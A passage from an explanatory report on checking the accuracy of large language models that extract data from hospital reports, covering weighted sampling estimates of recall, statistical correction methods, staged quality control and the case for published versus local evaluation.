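Each checked report must be weighted by the number of reports it represents. The 225 true positives then become 450 and the five misses become 50, so recall is 450/500, or 90%. Specificity, weighted the same way, is 98%. Without weights, recall would appear to be 225/230, or 98%, and specificity 931/1,026, or 91%.

The cheaper sample still leaves recall uncertain because the estimate depends on only five missed reports. Staff would have estimated recall at 96% if they had happened to draw two misses, or 82% if they had drawn ten. They also can't leave out the unflagged reports, since those contain every miss.

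Researchers can use the same labelled sample to correct a study's results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method called design-based supervised learning, which combines a few human labels with many LLM labels. It works even if the LLM's errors are strongly biased, as long as every report had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that keeping the LLM's probability for each answer, not just the answer, can make such corrections more efficient.

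### Quality control in daily use

In their 2026 review, Chen and colleagues recommend that hospitals extract, validate, review and release data in separate stages. In this process, software first rejects badly formatted or impossible values and sends doubtful cases to a person. Staff then test every update on a set of reports kept for that purpose and try it on a small scale before full release. They also record each version so they can return to an earlier one.

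Chen and colleagues present this process as an example and do not report testing it. Evidence for the individual methods comes mostly from other studies.

| Method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Check format and values automatically | Deleting numbers that were not in the report raised precision from 66% to 86% in one of the tests by Morgado and colleagues |
| Link each value to its source text | Helps reviewers, but Sinha and McDonald found that models often quoted genuine text that did not answer the question |
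| Send low-confidence cases to people | The model of Arya and colleagues was 85% accurate on all reports and 93% on those it classified with high confidence |
| Fix and record versions | Murin found that a smaller model changed the main reason for admission in nearly half of summaries |
| Monitor live results | Northwestern found and suspended its unreliable adrenal alerts |

Chen and colleagues also graded eight representative studies, placing two in the top tier, four in the middle and two at the bottom. The top two earned their grade for large tests on real-world data. One of them used Gemma 2 on 116,373 pathology reports from US veterans' hospitals and reached F1 scores of 95% to 99%. The grades reflect the systems' performance, not the quality controls. At least three of the eight systems predicted outcomes or screened patients instead of extracting stated facts.

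The field completeness rate, one of the recommended measures, could be misleading. It is the share of required fields that contain a valid value, so a model that fills fields with plausible but made-up values would score well. Hospitals should read it alongside precision.

### Whether local checks can replace good reporting

A hospital that has tested extraction software on 2,780 of its own labelled reports has little reason to care how the software scored elsewhere. Its own result reflects its radiologists' wording, its patients and the current version of the model. On this view, published accuracy figures mostly serve to promote the software, and hospitals would do better to spend their time testing it on their own reports.

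The argument is sound for a hospital that has already chosen its software and has the staff time for the test. If each report takes one minute to read, two annotators would each need about 46 hours to check one finding that occurs in 5% of reports. They could label other common findings at the same time, but rare ones would need a larger sample. New report templates would require more labelling.

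Hospitals also need published studies to decide what to test. Dozens of models are available, each with many prompts and settings, and if a hospital tried them all on one sample, the best result would be partly due to chance. A paper that gives the full prompt, the model version and the errors for each field lets staff start with two or three good candidates and focus on the fields most likely to fail. Information from hospitals that already use LLMs is a weak substitute for now, because *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* found that results from live systems came largely from vendors.

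Many people who use extracted data can't run a local check and must rely on what vendors and researchers report. Researchers who buy a dataset usually receive the extracted fields without the human labels used to calculate the accuracy figures, as Sondhi points out, and readers of the resulting study seldom have access to the patients' records.
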